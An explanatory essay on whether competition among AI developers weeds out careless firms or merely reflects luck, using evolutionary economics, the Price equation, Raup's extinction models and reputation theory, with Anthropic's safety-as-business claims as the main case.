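# Does Market Selection Among AI Developers Favor Safer Systems, or Just Luck?

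## What it would mean for the market to select for safety

AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train their own general-purpose AI models rather than build products on other companies' models. Many young industries go through a shakeout, in which the number of firms falls sharply, usually while total output keeps growing. AI development may be heading for one, and it is unclear which developers would survive. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four possible futures for the market, which differ in how much capital a developer needs and whether models become interchangeable. They range from one in which many companies catch up with the leaders at little cost to one in which only the largest technology companies can afford to take part.

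When firms leave an industry, the survivors may be better, or they may just be lucky or have an unrelated advantage such as a rich owner. If careless AI developers fail more often than careful ones, competition does part of a regulator's work without anyone inspecting a model. If they don't, a government that leaves safety to competition gets whatever level of safety the survivors happen to have. Care may also be a handicap, in which case exits would tend to make the industry less safe. Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether AI developers' safety records predict their survival, so any answer relies on theory, evidence from other industries, and the AI industry's short and messy record.

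### Profit decides who stays

Market selection is the process by which some firms grow and others shrink or disappear because of what they earn and what funding they can raise. The classic account is Armen Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). Economists usually explained what firms do by assuming that each one maximizes its profit. Alchian objected that under uncertainty an action has a range of possible outcomes, so "maximize profit" gives a manager no definite instruction. But he thought economists could do without the assumption, because the market keeps firms that make profits and removes those that make losses, regardless of whether those results came from foresight or luck.

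He gives the example of travelers who leave Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has gas stations, so before long only the travelers on that road are still moving, and an observer might call them wise. If the gas supply then moves to a different road, some of the stranded travelers can start up again, though none of the travelers has changed course.

The profits need only be positive, and they depend on how a firm compares with its rivals. "As in a race, the award goes to the relatively fastest," Alchian wrote, even if everyone loafs. So a market that favored safety would favor the safest developers available, which might still not be safe enough. Profit is what customers pay minus what the firm spends, so it doesn't directly measure quality, and it leaves out people who never bought the product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of non-consensual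 intimate imagery, where the harm to victims is not reflected in the cost of developing the system that made the images.

A firm's long survival can also be due to luck. Alchian borrowed a calculation from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, each pair playing until the winner of the first toss is back to even. At one toss a second, eight hours a day, a hundred-odd pairs would still be playing after ten years. If the players left the game to their heirs, about a dozen pairs would still be playing after a thousand years. Alchian concluded that we can learn nothing from a firm's hundredth birthday until we know how many firms started out, what risks they took, and how often. The same is true of a careful AI developer's survival.

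Milton Friedman made a stronger claim in 1953. He argued that firms that behave like informed profit maximizers, for whatever reason, prosper and expand, while the rest lose resources and need outside money to survive. He concluded that economists may treat the firms they observe as if they maximized profit.

*Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) uses a formal model to test Friedman's claim that markets select for firms that maximize profit. The claim holds under reasonable conditions when firms can grow only from their own retained earnings. It can fail when firms raise money from investors with differing expectations, because a firm's growth then depends on the wealth of the investors who favor it. Investors with mistaken beliefs may even get richer and keep funding a firm that does not maximize profit. This makes the claim harder to apply to AI, where developers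 depend heavily on outside capital.

Maximizing expected profit can also reduce a firm's chance of survival. Blume and Easley's later survey, *Market Competition and Selection* (2007), describes work by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner on firms whose profits are random. Owners who want the highest expected profit take out dividends once the firm's reserves reach a certain level. This caps the reserves, so a long enough run of losses will exhaust them. A different policy would give the firm the best chance of surviving. Safety therefore helps a developer survive only if it raises the developer's profit or appeal to investors and the resulting money keeps the firm alive, and neither is guaranteed.

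### What counts as safer, and what counts as gone

"Safer" can refer to a developer's safety investment or its safety record. Safety investment is the money, staff, and time a developer puts into preventing harm from its models, plus the sales it forgoes by holding a product back. Its safety record is the harm its systems cause or nearly cause. One would expect investment to improve the record, but a developer with few users can have a spotless record without investing in safety, and a developer with a large safety team and hundreds of millions of users can have a bad one.

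Investment in safety is an immediate cost, while a bad safety record hurts the developer's business only if somebody notices the harm and traces it back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists diffuse, delayed and hard-to-trace harms as cases where private firms have less reason to invest. A market could therefore reward a good safety record while penalizing the spending behind it.

A developer's record is a poor guide to its risk of causing a rare disaster. Suppose one developer has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a catastrophe, and another has a 5 percent chance. The probability that neither has caused one after five years is about 74 percent. In that case their records are identical, and customers and investors cannot tell from them that the second developer is five times as likely to cause a catastrophe in any given year.

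Survival needs the same care. A developer can exit, meaning that it ends as an independent developer, in several ways:

- it closes;
- it sells itself to another company;
- it merges with one;
- a larger firm hires away its team, leaving little behind;
- it gives up training models and carries on with products built on other companies' models.

Closure is the only kind of exit that looks much like death. A sale can return the owners many times what they invested, and some founders start companies hoping for one. The Chinese outlet TMTPost's *四位掌权者，四种命运* ("Four people in power, four fates"), from August 2026, describes how Elon Musk's xAI in effect reached the public stock market by merging with SpaceX. That is an exit by the definition above, but it would be odd to call it a failure. Other sales are rescues. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a bust could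 let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. If careful developers made attractive purchases, for example, a tally that counted every sale as a death would make the market appear to punish care when buyers were paying for it.

Selection also affects how much each developer grows, so growth has to count alongside survival. A scrupulous developer might survive for decades while its market share shrinks to almost nothing, and its safety practices would then protect hardly anyone.

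### Selectivity

Selectivity is the link between a trait and the chance of exit, other traits held equal. Take two developers of the same size and age, with the same cash in the bank and the same kind of owner, one safer than the other. If the safer one is less likely to exit, selectivity on safety is positive. If its chances are the same, selectivity is zero, and if it is more likely to exit, selectivity is negative. Zero does not mean that exits are random, since the market may be selecting fiercely on cash. (The paleontologist David Raup sorted extinctions along similar lines, into those that strike at random, those that spare the better adapted, and those that select on traits unrelated to fitness in normal times.)

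The condition "other traits held equal" matters because selection on one trait can also change the average of another. Holm, Andersen and Metcalfe (2016), in *Confounded, augmented and constrained replicator dynamics*, borrow a distinction from biologists who study breeding. The selection differential is the whole change in a trait's average that selection causes, including change from selection on other traits. The selection gradient, which corresponds to selectivity, is the trait's direct effect on a firm's growth once a regression has accounted for the other traits in the analysis.

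A trait can become more common across an industry even when it slows the growth of the firms that have it. Holm and colleagues simulated populations of 100 firms under a growth rule that penalized one trait and rewarded two others, then increased the correlation between the penalized trait and one of the rewarded ones. At high correlations, the average of the penalized trait rose in some runs, although it was still slowing every firm that had it. Similarly, if the best-funded AI developers are also the ones that spend on safety, that spending could become more common across the industry while slowing the growth of each firm that does it.

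What the market selects for can also change. In *Population Thinking and Evolutionary Economic Analysis* (2004), Andersen points out that selection favors members that exploit openings quickly when a population has plenty of room to grow, and members well adapted to crowding when it doesn't. The same safety team might therefore affect a developer's success quite differently during an AI boom than during the shakeout after it.

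### The Price equation

Selectivity describes the chances of individual firms. The public is affected by the industry as a whole, and the useful measure for that is average safety weighted by firm size, because a big developer's models reach more people. George Price (1970) found a general way to split the change in such an average into parts. He was writing about genes but also gave an example with students. If students with higher IQs are more likely to pass a course, those who complete it will have a higher average IQ than those who enrolled, even though no individual's IQ has changed.

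For AI developers, let z be a firm's safety score and w its growth factor, meaning its size at the end of a period divided by its size at the start. A firm that grows by 30 percent has a w of 1.3, and one that closes has a w of 0. Then

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

where Δ means "change in", a bar marks an average weighted by starting size, E is also such an average, and Cov(w, z) is the covariance, which is positive when safer firms grow faster. In words, the average changes partly because firms with different scores grow at different rates, and partly because firms change their own scores.

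Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, starts from each firm's share of the total, q, which becomes q′ = qw/w̄ by the end of the period. The change in the average score is Σq′z′ − Σqz. Adding and subtracting Σq′z turns this into Σ(q′ − q)z + Σq′(z′ − z). The first sum, which comes from changing shares, is the covariance term, or selection, and the second, which comes from changing scores, is everything else.

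Three invented developers of equal size have safety scores of 2, 4 and 6. The first two stay the same size and the third grows by 30 percent, so their growth factors are 1.0, 1.0 and 1.3, with a mean of 1.1. The covariance of growth and safety is 0.2. Dividing that by 1.1 gives 0.18, so the average safety score, weighted by size, rises from 4 to 4.18. It rises because the safest firm's share of the industry grows from a third to about 39 percent, even though no firm has become safer.

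No developer exited either, and exits can move the average much further. If the developer scoring 2 had closed and the others had grown as before, the average would have jumped to 5.13, whereas losing the developer scoring 6 instead would have dropped it to 3. In an industry this small, one bankruptcy caused by bad luck can make it look as if the market selected for or against safety. Mergers can be handled the same way, because Frank's version allows a descendant to have several ancestors, each credited with a fraction of it. A developer that sells itself therefore need not be counted as leaving no descendants. A newly founded developer is harder to place because it has no ancestor in the starting population.

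It would be a mistake to read the 0.18 as proof that safety pays. The equation is an identity, true of any set of numbers, and as *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) stresses, its covariance term carries no causal claim. Safety may have caused the growth, growth may have paid for the safety, or some third thing may lie behind both. Suppose the developer scoring 6 also has a wealthy parent company and the other two have none. Those two differ in safety, 2 against 4, and grow at exactly the same rate. A regression on both traits would credit the parent with all of the extra growth and safety with none of it, so selectivity on safety would be zero, and the average would still climb to 4.18. (Three firms could never settle the matter, since a regression with two traits fits any three such firms perfectly. Real AI developers are more numerous than that, but not by a comfortable margin.)

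If each of the three developers also cuts its own score by 0.5 during the same period, the selection term is still +0.18, but the other term is now −0.5, and the average falls from 4 to 3.68. The industry becomes less safe even though selection favored the safer firm. According to Frank, the other term covers every force that the selection term leaves out. For AI developers, this would include new laws, new owners, imitation of whichever rival seems to be winning, and changes in priorities inside the surviving firms.

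Competition can also work through this term, by changing what firms do rather than which firms remain. In the game-theoretic model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), competition among companies that build on a language model generally pushes them to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profit. The language model's provider may invest too little, because it does not capture the full value of its spending. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) is more pessimistic about developers of the most advanced models, because the race for dominance and the struggle to stay solvent probably reinforce each other and push care over extreme risks further below the efficient level.

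## How paleontologists tell selective extinction from bad luck

Almost every species that has ever lived is extinct, and for more than a decade David Raup questioned the assumption that the extinct ones had something wrong with them. In his 1991 article *Extinction*, he noted that dinosaurs and mammals had lived side by side for about 140 million years before the dinosaurs died out. The two groups differ in so many ways that almost any difference could be used to explain the outcome, but the only hard evidence that dinosaurs were inferior was that they had gone extinct. It is easy to use the same circular reasoning when a company fails.

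### The trilobite test

To get around this, Raup worked out what luck alone would do and then checked whether the fossils fit. He applied this method to the trilobites, crab-like sea animals that account for about three-quarters of the known fossil species from the Cambrian period. They had all disappeared by the end of the Permian, 350 million years after the Cambrian began. In *Extinction*, an earlier article with the same title, Raup (1981) asked whether such a large group could have died out by chance.

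Raup assumed that every species has a fixed chance per million years of splitting to form a new species, and the same chance of dying out. The number of species in a group then rises and falls at random, and if it reaches zero, the group is extinct. Francis Galton had used a similar model to explain why surnames disappear. The London Review of Books' *Extinction*, a review of Raup's later book, gives an example from Thomas Malthus, who listed the prominent families of Berne between 1583 and 1783. Three-quarters of the names vanished, although the city's middle class stayed about the same size.

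If λ is the rate of both splitting and dying out, and a group starts with *a* species, the probability that the whole group has vanished by time *t* is

P = (λt / (1 + λt))ᵃ

The fraction in brackets is the chance that a given starting species has no living descendants. The formula raises it to the power *a* because every starting species' line has to die out for the group to go extinct.

Raup had estimated that marine invertebrate species last 11.1 million years on average, which makes λ about 0.09 per million years. He assumed that 6,000 trilobite species were alive at one time in the Cambrian, three-quarters of an estimated 8,000 species of shelf-dwelling invertebrates. With these figures, each starting species has about a 97 percent chance of leaving no descendants after 350 million years, so about 185 of the 6,000 lines should have survived. The chance that all 6,000 would die out is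 about 10⁻⁸¹, so luck of this kind can't explain the trilobites' extinction.

Raup next asked how large a disadvantage would explain the trilobites' extinction. He kept their rate of splitting, λ, at 0.09 and raised their extinction rate, μ. The term in brackets then becomes μ(E − 1) / (λE − μ), where E = e^((λ − μ)t). The chance that the whole group dies out is about 1 percent when μ is 0.105, 37 percent when it is 0.11, and 99 percent when it is 0.125. At these extinction rates, trilobite species would have lasted 14 to 28 percent less time than other marine invertebrate species, so a fairly modest disadvantage can wipe out a dominant group if it persists long enough.

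Raup also considered the possibility that species die mainly in rare catastrophes that kill at random, rather than through steady bad luck. He simulated ten groups of species, one of which started with 75 percent of the total, and let catastrophes of varying sizes strike over 590 million simulated years. The worst could kill 96 percent of all species, after which the survivors branched at random until the total recovered. The dominant group never died out completely, even when it started with only 750 species. The small groups did much worse. In one run, the other nine groups started with 27 species each, and only three survived.

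Raup concluded that "bad genes" were the most reasonable explanation for the loss of the trilobites, given what paleontologists knew in 1981. He had doubts about the data, since fossils record only a fraction of past species. He wrote that chance would become a workable explanation if either the number of species or their average duration was really a tenth of his estimate. But under his formula for steady bad luck, cutting either figure to a tenth leaves the probability of losing all trilobites by chance below 1 in 100 million, while cutting both raises it to about 15 percent. Even if his conclusion is right, it shows only that trilobites had some disadvantage, not which trait was responsible.

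### The trouble with small groups

The same formula gives a very different result for a handful of companies. Suppose three AI developers share a trait, such as unusually long testing before each release. Each has an exit rate of 0.1 a year, and new developers with the same trait split off from existing ones at the same rate, perhaps because staff leave to found their own companies. After 20 years λt is 2, so each developer's line has a two-thirds chance of having died out. The chance that all three lines have died out is (2/3)³, or about 30 percent, so their disappearance would be weak evidence that long testing is bad for business.

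Suppose long testing is a handicap that shortens a developer's expected life by 20 percent, from ten years to eight. The chance that all three lines vanish then rises from about 30 percent to about 45 percent. The same handicap raises the trilobites' chance of extinction from 10⁻⁸¹ to about 63 percent. So the trilobites' extinction is overwhelming evidence of a handicap, while the loss of the three developers barely favors a handicap over luck.

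Fossil data can have the same weakness. Raup (1995), in *The Role of Extinction in Evolution*, discussed a count of 117 vertebrate genera (groups of closely related species) that lived in western North America near the end of the Cretaceous period, about 66 million years ago. Of these, 50 (43 percent) died out at or near the end of the period, including all 22 dinosaur genera. If every genus had faced the same 43 percent risk, the chance of losing all 22 would have been less than 1 in 100 million.

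Luck alone could explain why only 8 of the 24 mammal genera died, so the low losses are weak evidence that mammals were hardier than average. If every genus had a 43 percent risk, losses that low or lower would occur about one time in four. The amphibians also lost a third of their genera, but Raup pointed out that a sample of 12 is much too small to support the common claim that they survived with little difficulty. A list of leading AI developers would be closer in length to the amphibian list than to the trilobite list, so only a very lopsided result would be good evidence of selection.

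Researchers also have to account for rarity before attributing an extinction to any other trait. *When are extinctions simply bad luck?*, a paper for conservation biologists, points out that rare species die out by chance more often than common ones. If careful AI developers tend to be small, their size alone may explain some of their exits.

The event that kills off a species may also matter less than an earlier one that left it vulnerable. In Raup's simulations, a catastrophe sometimes cut a group down to a few species, and a minor extinction killed the rest millions of years later. In his 1991 article, Raup describes the heath hen, a bird once common from Maine to Virginia. By 1870 hunting had reduced it to a single island. It recovered to about 2,000 birds by 1915, but then a fire, a hard winter, an influx of goshawks and a poultry disease struck in quick succession, and it is now extinct.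 An AI developer could likewise lose most of its funding in a crash, struggle on for years, and then close after losing a lawsuit. Someone listing the causes of such failures would probably record the lawsuit rather than the crash.

### Bullets, fair games and wanton extinction

Raup used his title again for a book in 1991, which described three ways extinction can work.

In a *field of bullets*, species go extinct at random, whatever their traits. *The expected loss of feature diversity (versus phylogenetic diversity) following rapid extinction* formally defines this as every species surviving independently with the same probability. Whole groups can still disappear this way if they have few species.

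In a *fair game*, the species better adapted to their ordinary lives survive. Darwin saw extinction this way, and his view resembles the hope that competition will eliminate careless AI developers.

*Wanton extinction* is also selective, but the traits that decide survival are unrelated to fitness in normal times. If only developers with rich parent companies survived a shakeout, an observer could predict the survivors quite well, even though safety records played no part.

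The line between a fair game and wanton extinction can be blurry. Jablonski (2005), in *Mass extinctions and macroevolution*, discusses diatoms, single-celled algae, some of which can wait out bad conditions as resting spores. The spores may have evolved to cope with seasonal shortages of light and nutrients, and they may also have carried diatoms through the disaster at the end of the Cretaceous. The trait was useful in ordinary times, but surviving a global catastrophe was a lucky side effect. (Most modern spores are not known to last more than a few years, so this explanation works only if the worst of the disaster was short.)

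In the book, Raup counted the trilobites as "One vote for bad genes" but thought most species die out because they are unlucky, according to passages reprinted in Sandwalk's blog post *Good Science Writers* (2008). He called this his best guess and acknowledged that most paleontologists and biologists disagreed. His broad idea of bad luck included stresses that a species had never met in its evolution and had no time to adapt to. Some species might withstand such stresses better than others, so an unlucky species could be a victim of wanton extinction rather than of a random bullet.

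*Identifying the most surprising victims of mass extinction events*, a later paper, reports that extinction patterns rarely fit a pure field of bullets model and are often strongly selective by ecology, environment or geography.

Luck and selection can also work together. *Models for species evolution with random deaths* (2026) examines a model in which species above a certain level of fitness have some chance of surviving forever. Adding random deaths removes that chance, so every species eventually dies. Yet in one worked case, the species alive in the long run come from roughly the top half of the fitness scale. The death of one fit species is therefore weak evidence about whether selection is at work, as is the failure of one careful developer. The average among the survivors is more informative, provided there are enough of them.

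### What protects a species can change in a crisis

Paleontologists distinguish *background extinction*, the steady loss of species in ordinary times, from *mass extinctions*, the rare episodes in which a large share disappears at once. Raup thought the division was arbitrary, like the wind speed at which a storm becomes a hurricane. He saw no gap between the two and calculated that the five largest events account for only about 4 percent of all extinctions in the past 600 million years. Jablonski argues that the apparent continuity may come from including very early periods, when background extinction was unusually high. Once researchers allow for that, at least three of the five events are distinct from background extinction.

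Jablonski puts less weight on the difference in scale than on the difference in which traits help a genus survive. His clearest example comes from bivalves, the group that includes clams and scallops. In the 140 million years before the end-Cretaceous extinction, genera that lived on the surface of the sea floor, such as scallops, died out sooner than burrowing genera, such as cockles. The median durations of the two groups differed by 50 percent. But in each of the last three mass extinctions, the two groups died out at statistically indistinguishable rates.

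Part of the difference in ordinary times could be an artifact. Burrowing bivalves have less durable shells, so paleontologists may lump several poorly preserved genera into one that seems to have lasted longer. Jablonski doubts that this explains everything, since the difference disappears during mass extinctions. Local abundance, body size, the number of species in a genus and the geographic range of each species also made little difference to which genera survived the end-Cretaceous extinction, although researchers had shown or expected each to matter in ordinary times.

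Genera spread over a wide area still tended to survive mass extinctions better. Jablonski lists studies that found this in each of the five mass extinctions, though end-Cretaceous sea urchins are an exception. A genus can be widespread because its species are, or because it has many local species in different places. Among 213 genera of living bivalves on the Pacific coast of the Americas, Jablonski and his coworkers found no significant relation between a genus's range and the typical range of its species. So a wide range can protect a genus even when each of its species lives in a small area. A large company with many lines of business might protect its AI division in a similar way, whatever the quality of the division's models.

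A much larger analysis confirms that a wide geographic range protects genera less during mass extinctions than at other times. Monarrez, Heim and Payne (2023), in *Reduced strength and increased variability of extinction selectivity during mass extinctions*, studied 6,562 genera in five classes of marine animals: bivalves, snails and their relatives, trilobites, and two classes of brachiopods, which are shelled animals that resemble clams. They estimated how geographic range and body size each related to the odds of extinction. To help separate genera that died out from genera that nobody happened to find, they used a method from ecology, in which researchers mark the animals they catch and use later catches to estimate how many have died and how many they missed.

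Between mass extinctions, a narrow range was strongly associated with extinction in all five classes. During mass extinctions, the association weakened for bivalves and snails and was no longer statistically significant for the other three classes. Body size was a weaker predictor than range between mass extinctions, and its effect during them varied by class.

The contrast rests on 81 background intervals but only 5 mass extinctions. Averaging over so many background intervals could make ordinary times look more consistent than they were. For the two classes of brachiopods, the best-supported model had no change between ordinary times and mass extinctions. The evidence for a change is stronger for the other three classes.

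Paleontologists still disagree about how much a wide geographic range helps in a mass extinction. Some, including Jablonski, emphasize that it is still one of the few traits that protect genera in at least some of these events. In *Selectivity of mass extinctions* (2023), Payne, Al Aswad and colleagues emphasize that range matters less than in ordinary times and that the anatomy of breathing and circulation matters more, perhaps because it affects how well animals tolerate rapid changes in oxygen, temperature and acidity.

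Some of the disagreement may come from measurement. Fossils from a long background interval can add up to a fairly complete map of where a genus lived, but fossils from the short period just before a mass extinction give a patchier one. Errors in measuring a trait usually make its effect look weaker than it is. Scoring AI developers on safety with a crude index would carry the same risk of missing real selectivity.

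Mass extinctions also do not all select for the same traits. In *How predictable are mass extinction events?*, Foster, Allen and colleagues (2023) trained a machine learning model to predict which genera died in one mass extinction, then tested it on another. They scored it on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The model scored between 0.72 and 0.80 on other genera from the same extinction, but on a different extinction, four of the six combinations scored between 0.53 and 0.61. Some effects reversed. For example, animals with massive skeletons of calcium carbonate tended to die in the end-Permian extinction and to survive the end-Cretaceous one.

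Surviving one crisis may not prepare a group for the next, either. Jablonski thinks a genus probably doesn't pass its wide range on to the genera that descend from it. If so, the protection doesn't build up, and the survivors' descendants become vulnerable again.

For AI, this means a trait that helps developers in a boom could stop helping when money runs short, which might happen after the fall in AI shares in late 2026. It also means one shakeout is an unreliable guide to another.

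### Hitchhiking

A trait can survive an extinction without helping its carriers survive, if it occurs together with another trait that protects them. Biologists call this *hitchhiking*. Holm and colleagues found the same effect in their simulated firms.

Hitchhiking makes causes hard to identify. Jablonski gives the example of bryozoans, tiny animals that live in colonies. Those with complex colonies generally resisted background extinction better than those with simple ones, but they were more likely to die out in the mass extinctions of the Paleozoic era. Genera with complex colonies also tended to have narrower ranges, so narrow range rather than complexity may have caused these losses. Among four-legged animals at the end of the Cretaceous, the possible reasons for survival include small bodies, large populations, freshwater habitats, wide ranges and food chains based on dead matter.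 These traits tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell which one mattered.

Monarrez and colleagues put body size and geographic range into the same statistical model and found that size was still related to extinction after they accounted for range. That made it less likely that size only seemed to matter because it was correlated with range, though it could still be correlated with some other cause they had not measured.

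Hitchhiking may also explain how ways of life survive mass extinctions. Paleontologists define a bivalve's way of life by how it moves, feeds and attaches itself, and by where it lives in or on the sea floor. About 74 percent of bivalve genera died in the end-Permian extinction and 64 percent in the end-Cretaceous one, yet almost every way of life survived both. Simulations that remove the same share of genera at random eliminate more ways of life, so chance is not a good explanation. The losses must have fallen most heavily on the ways of life with the most genera.

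Some evidence suggests that the rarer ways of life survived because they included geographically widespread genera. Other explanations are possible, such as local refuges or bodies that happened to tolerate the new conditions. Whatever the cause, the number of extinct genera would have been a poor guide to which ways of life remained. Similarly, a shakeout in AI could close most developers and still leave every safety practice in use somewhere. It could also close a single small developer and end a practice that nobody else had adopted.

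### Where the analogy fails

A company can change its safety policy quickly, whereas a scallop can't start burrowing when conditions get worse. A developer that was careful before a shakeout may therefore be careless by the end of it. Fossil tests mostly ignore this kind of change, which the second term of the Price equation measures. To test whether survival depended on safety, a researcher would have to measure each developer's safety before the crisis began. Otherwise, if a developer running out of money cut its safety team shortly before it closed, the cut might be mistaken for a cause of the failure.

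Companies also copy one another. Animals inherit most of their traits, so when a lineage ends, the traits unique to it usually end too. But an AI developer can publish a testing method that its rivals adopt, or its staff can take the method to their next employer. The method may then outlive the company by decades, so we can infer little from the company's fate about whether the method was worth having.

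Mergers have no good equivalent among animals. The closest is what Raup called pseudoextinction, in which one species gradually evolves into another and so disappears from the record without dying out. He wanted to exclude these cases from his analysis, but paleontologists usually can't identify them from fossils. Researchers who study companies can often learn from contracts and news reports what happened to the staff, models and owners, but they still have to decide how to count a developer whose team survives inside a larger company that takes little interest in safety.

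A government or a wealthy investor may also rescue an AI developer that would otherwise close, whereas no one could rescue the ammonites from extinction. The rescuer may choose a developer because of its safety record, its military value or its owner's connections.

The biggest difference between extinction and market selection may be foresight. Raup argued that successful species die from stresses too rare for natural selection to have prepared them. A developer can prepare for an accident that has never happened. Investors can fund a careful developer because they expect customers or regulators to demand safety later, or abandon a developer before anything has gone wrong. Market selection therefore depends partly on people's expectations, which can be wrong. One developer's carelessness could also cause a crisis that threatens its more careful rivals, whereas animals have no effect on whether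 an asteroid hits.

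## The view that the market rewards safer developers

A careless AI developer can lose customers and investors long before it causes a disaster. On the most hopeful view of market selection, this happens often enough to make safety profitable. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the view's main advocate among developers. Its *Making AI systems you can rely on* lists "Ignite a race to the top on safety" as a company value. The same passage describes building trustworthy and secure systems as a shared responsibility, "and the market agrees".

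"Race to the top" covers two claims. One is that rivals will copy a careful developer. Time's 2024 profile *Inside Anthropic* describes the company's pledge not to release models above certain capability levels until it has strong enough safeguards. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, hoped this would push rivals to make similar commitments and eventually lead to binding regulation. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later released similar policies, though Dubach's *Two Anthropics* points out that regulatory pressure could also explain the resemblance. Imitation, which falls under the second term of the Price equation, could make the whole industry safer without any careless developer losing customers.

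Market selection depends on the other claim, that being careful wins business. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, made this claim in a Stanford interview published by McDowell (2026), saying, "It's actually really good for business to be safe." She said that Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses, which don't want a model that makes things up or gives harmful answers. Safety and revenue had therefore been completely aligned until recently, she said.

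People outside the company make similar arguments. Some want AI safety to grow into an industry of its own, as cybersecurity did once data breaches became expensive. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst says a safety problem can hurt investors through legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployment and lost trust among business customers.

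### How care could pay

A bank that offers its clients a chatbot takes the blame if the chatbot insults them or leaks their data, so it has a reason to choose a developer it trusts. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, reports that Salesforce's customers in finance and health care pushed it to work more closely with Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure than its competitors. Dario Amodei told Kahn that the incentives are worse for developers that serve consumers, since those that rely on advertising gain from making their products addictive.

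It is hard to say how much of this is demand for safety. Kahn attributes Claude's success with businesses largely to its performance on the tasks they care about, especially coding. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic's Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* describes a 2026 survey of 820 AI platform decision-makers, whose leading measures of success were productivity (55 percent) and cost reduction (51 percent). Buyers with those priorities would still avoid a model that keeps making mistakes, but they have less reason to pay for protection against harm to strangers. Advertising safety may also backfire. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's emphasis on safety has reassured corporate buyers, but suggests that Dario Amodei's constant talk of danger may be adding to distrust of AI. It points to airlines, which learned that advertising safety can make passengers more afraid.

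Courts can make carelessness expensive even when customers stay. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit from authors over its use of pirated books, and Kahn writes that losing in court might have bankrupted the company. That case was about copyright, but a lawsuit over a serious accident could threaten a developer in the same way. Insurers could charge careless developers more before any harm happens, but they would have to estimate the risk, which is hard for a kind of accident that has never occurred.

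Careful developers may also find it easier to hire. According to Kahn, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it was putting commercial products ahead of safety. OpenAI's reputation among its own staff thus helped create one of its strongest rivals. But any hiring advantage lasts only as long as people believe in the employer's commitment to safety. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that by November 2026, Anthropic was losing allies in the safety movement that had helped create it.

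Some safety methods also improve the product. Anthropic trains Claude on a written set of principles, which it calls constitutional AI, and studies how to make models do what people intend. A model that follows instructions reliably is safer and more useful. Other safeguards do nothing for the ordinary customer. For example, Anthropic keeps some papers on dangerous viruses out of Claude's training data, and most customers would not notice if it stopped.

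A safeguard can drive customers away. Many businesses wanted Anthropic to keep none of their data, but the company needed to monitor how people used its Fable models to catch misuse. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists this dispute as one reason Anthropic grew more slowly in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a solution, developed with more than 100 customers, that stores the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. Customer pressure led to a design that may serve both aims, but it also led Anthropic to exempt eligible customers from data retention until the new system was ready.

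### What a good name has to be worth

Klein and Leffler (1981) set out the economic theory behind this view in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*. They asked when a firm would keep its promises about quality if no court could enforce them. They assumed that managers care only about money and that buyers can't fully judge a product before buying it. A firm can therefore cut corners, sell the result at full price and keep the difference, but it loses later sales when customers find out and stop buying.

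Losing customers hurts a firm only if selling to them was profitable. Under perfect competition, the price just covers the cost of making a high-quality product. Klein and Leffler showed that a firm would then always do better by cheating, even if every customer heard about it at once. To stay honest, a firm needs to keep earning a premium over its costs. Adam Smith had similarly noticed that goldsmiths earned more than equally skilled workers because customers trusted them with precious metals. Price competition among AI developers could therefore make them less careful by eroding the profits that a good reputation protects.

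In simplified form, let S be the one-time saving from cutting corners, π the yearly premium and r the interest rate. A premium that continues forever is worth π/r today, so the firm keeps its quality up if

π / r ≥ S

Suppose an AI developer could save $1 billion by skipping safety tests, and the interest rate is 10 percent. If customers are sure to notice and leave, a premium of $100 million a year is enough to deter the developer, because that income is worth $1 billion today.

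Klein and Leffler assumed that customers share everything they learn at no cost, and noted that poorer communication would raise the premium needed. If customers notice skipped tests with probability p, the expected loss is only p × π/r. If that probability is 20 percent, the developer needs a premium of $500 million a year to stay honest. The required premium is the same if the developer can skip the tests every year until customers notice.

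The same arithmetic shows how courts, laws and the fear of bankruptcy change the incentive. All the figures are invented.

| Situation | Yearly premium needed |
|---|---|
| Customers are sure to notice | $100 million |
| Customers notice with probability 20 percent | $500 million |
| The same, and the developer also pays $2 billion in damages if they notice | $300 million |
| Probability 20 percent, but a law already enforces most of the tests, so skipping the rest saves only $400 million | $200 million |
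| Customers are sure to notice, but the developer has a 30 percent chance each year of failing for other reasons | about $570 million |

A developer that expects to fail soon has little reason to protect its reputation. The incentive to be careful is therefore likely to weaken during a shakeout, just when competition determines which developers survive.

In the full model, cheating lowers the cost of each unit, so a firm that cheats will want to sell more at the high price, and a larger premium makes this more tempting. Klein and Leffler found that a large enough premium still deters cheating unless cheating increases output enormously. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the increase would have to be more than 20 times what the firm would otherwise sell.

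Customers also have to know whose product failed. Klein and Leffler noted that if they don't, the whole industry loses sales, rather than just the firm responsible. This could easily happen in AI, where people often use a product without knowing which developer's model it runs on.

A firm that invests in things that would be worthless without its good name shows that it has something to lose. Klein and Leffler saw advertising as such an investment, and so as a sign that a firm is likely to keep its promises. Anthropic's reputation for safety may have a similar effect, since a scandal would probably hurt Anthropic more than it would hurt a rival that had promised less. Thompson (2026) is less trusting, arguing in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that the company's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it license to favor its business aggressively.

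### Rare disasters

The argument is strongest for harms that customers can see and that fall on them, such as a coding tool deleting their files. A catastrophe may meet neither condition, since customers can learn little about rare risks from a clean record and many of the victims would not be customers.

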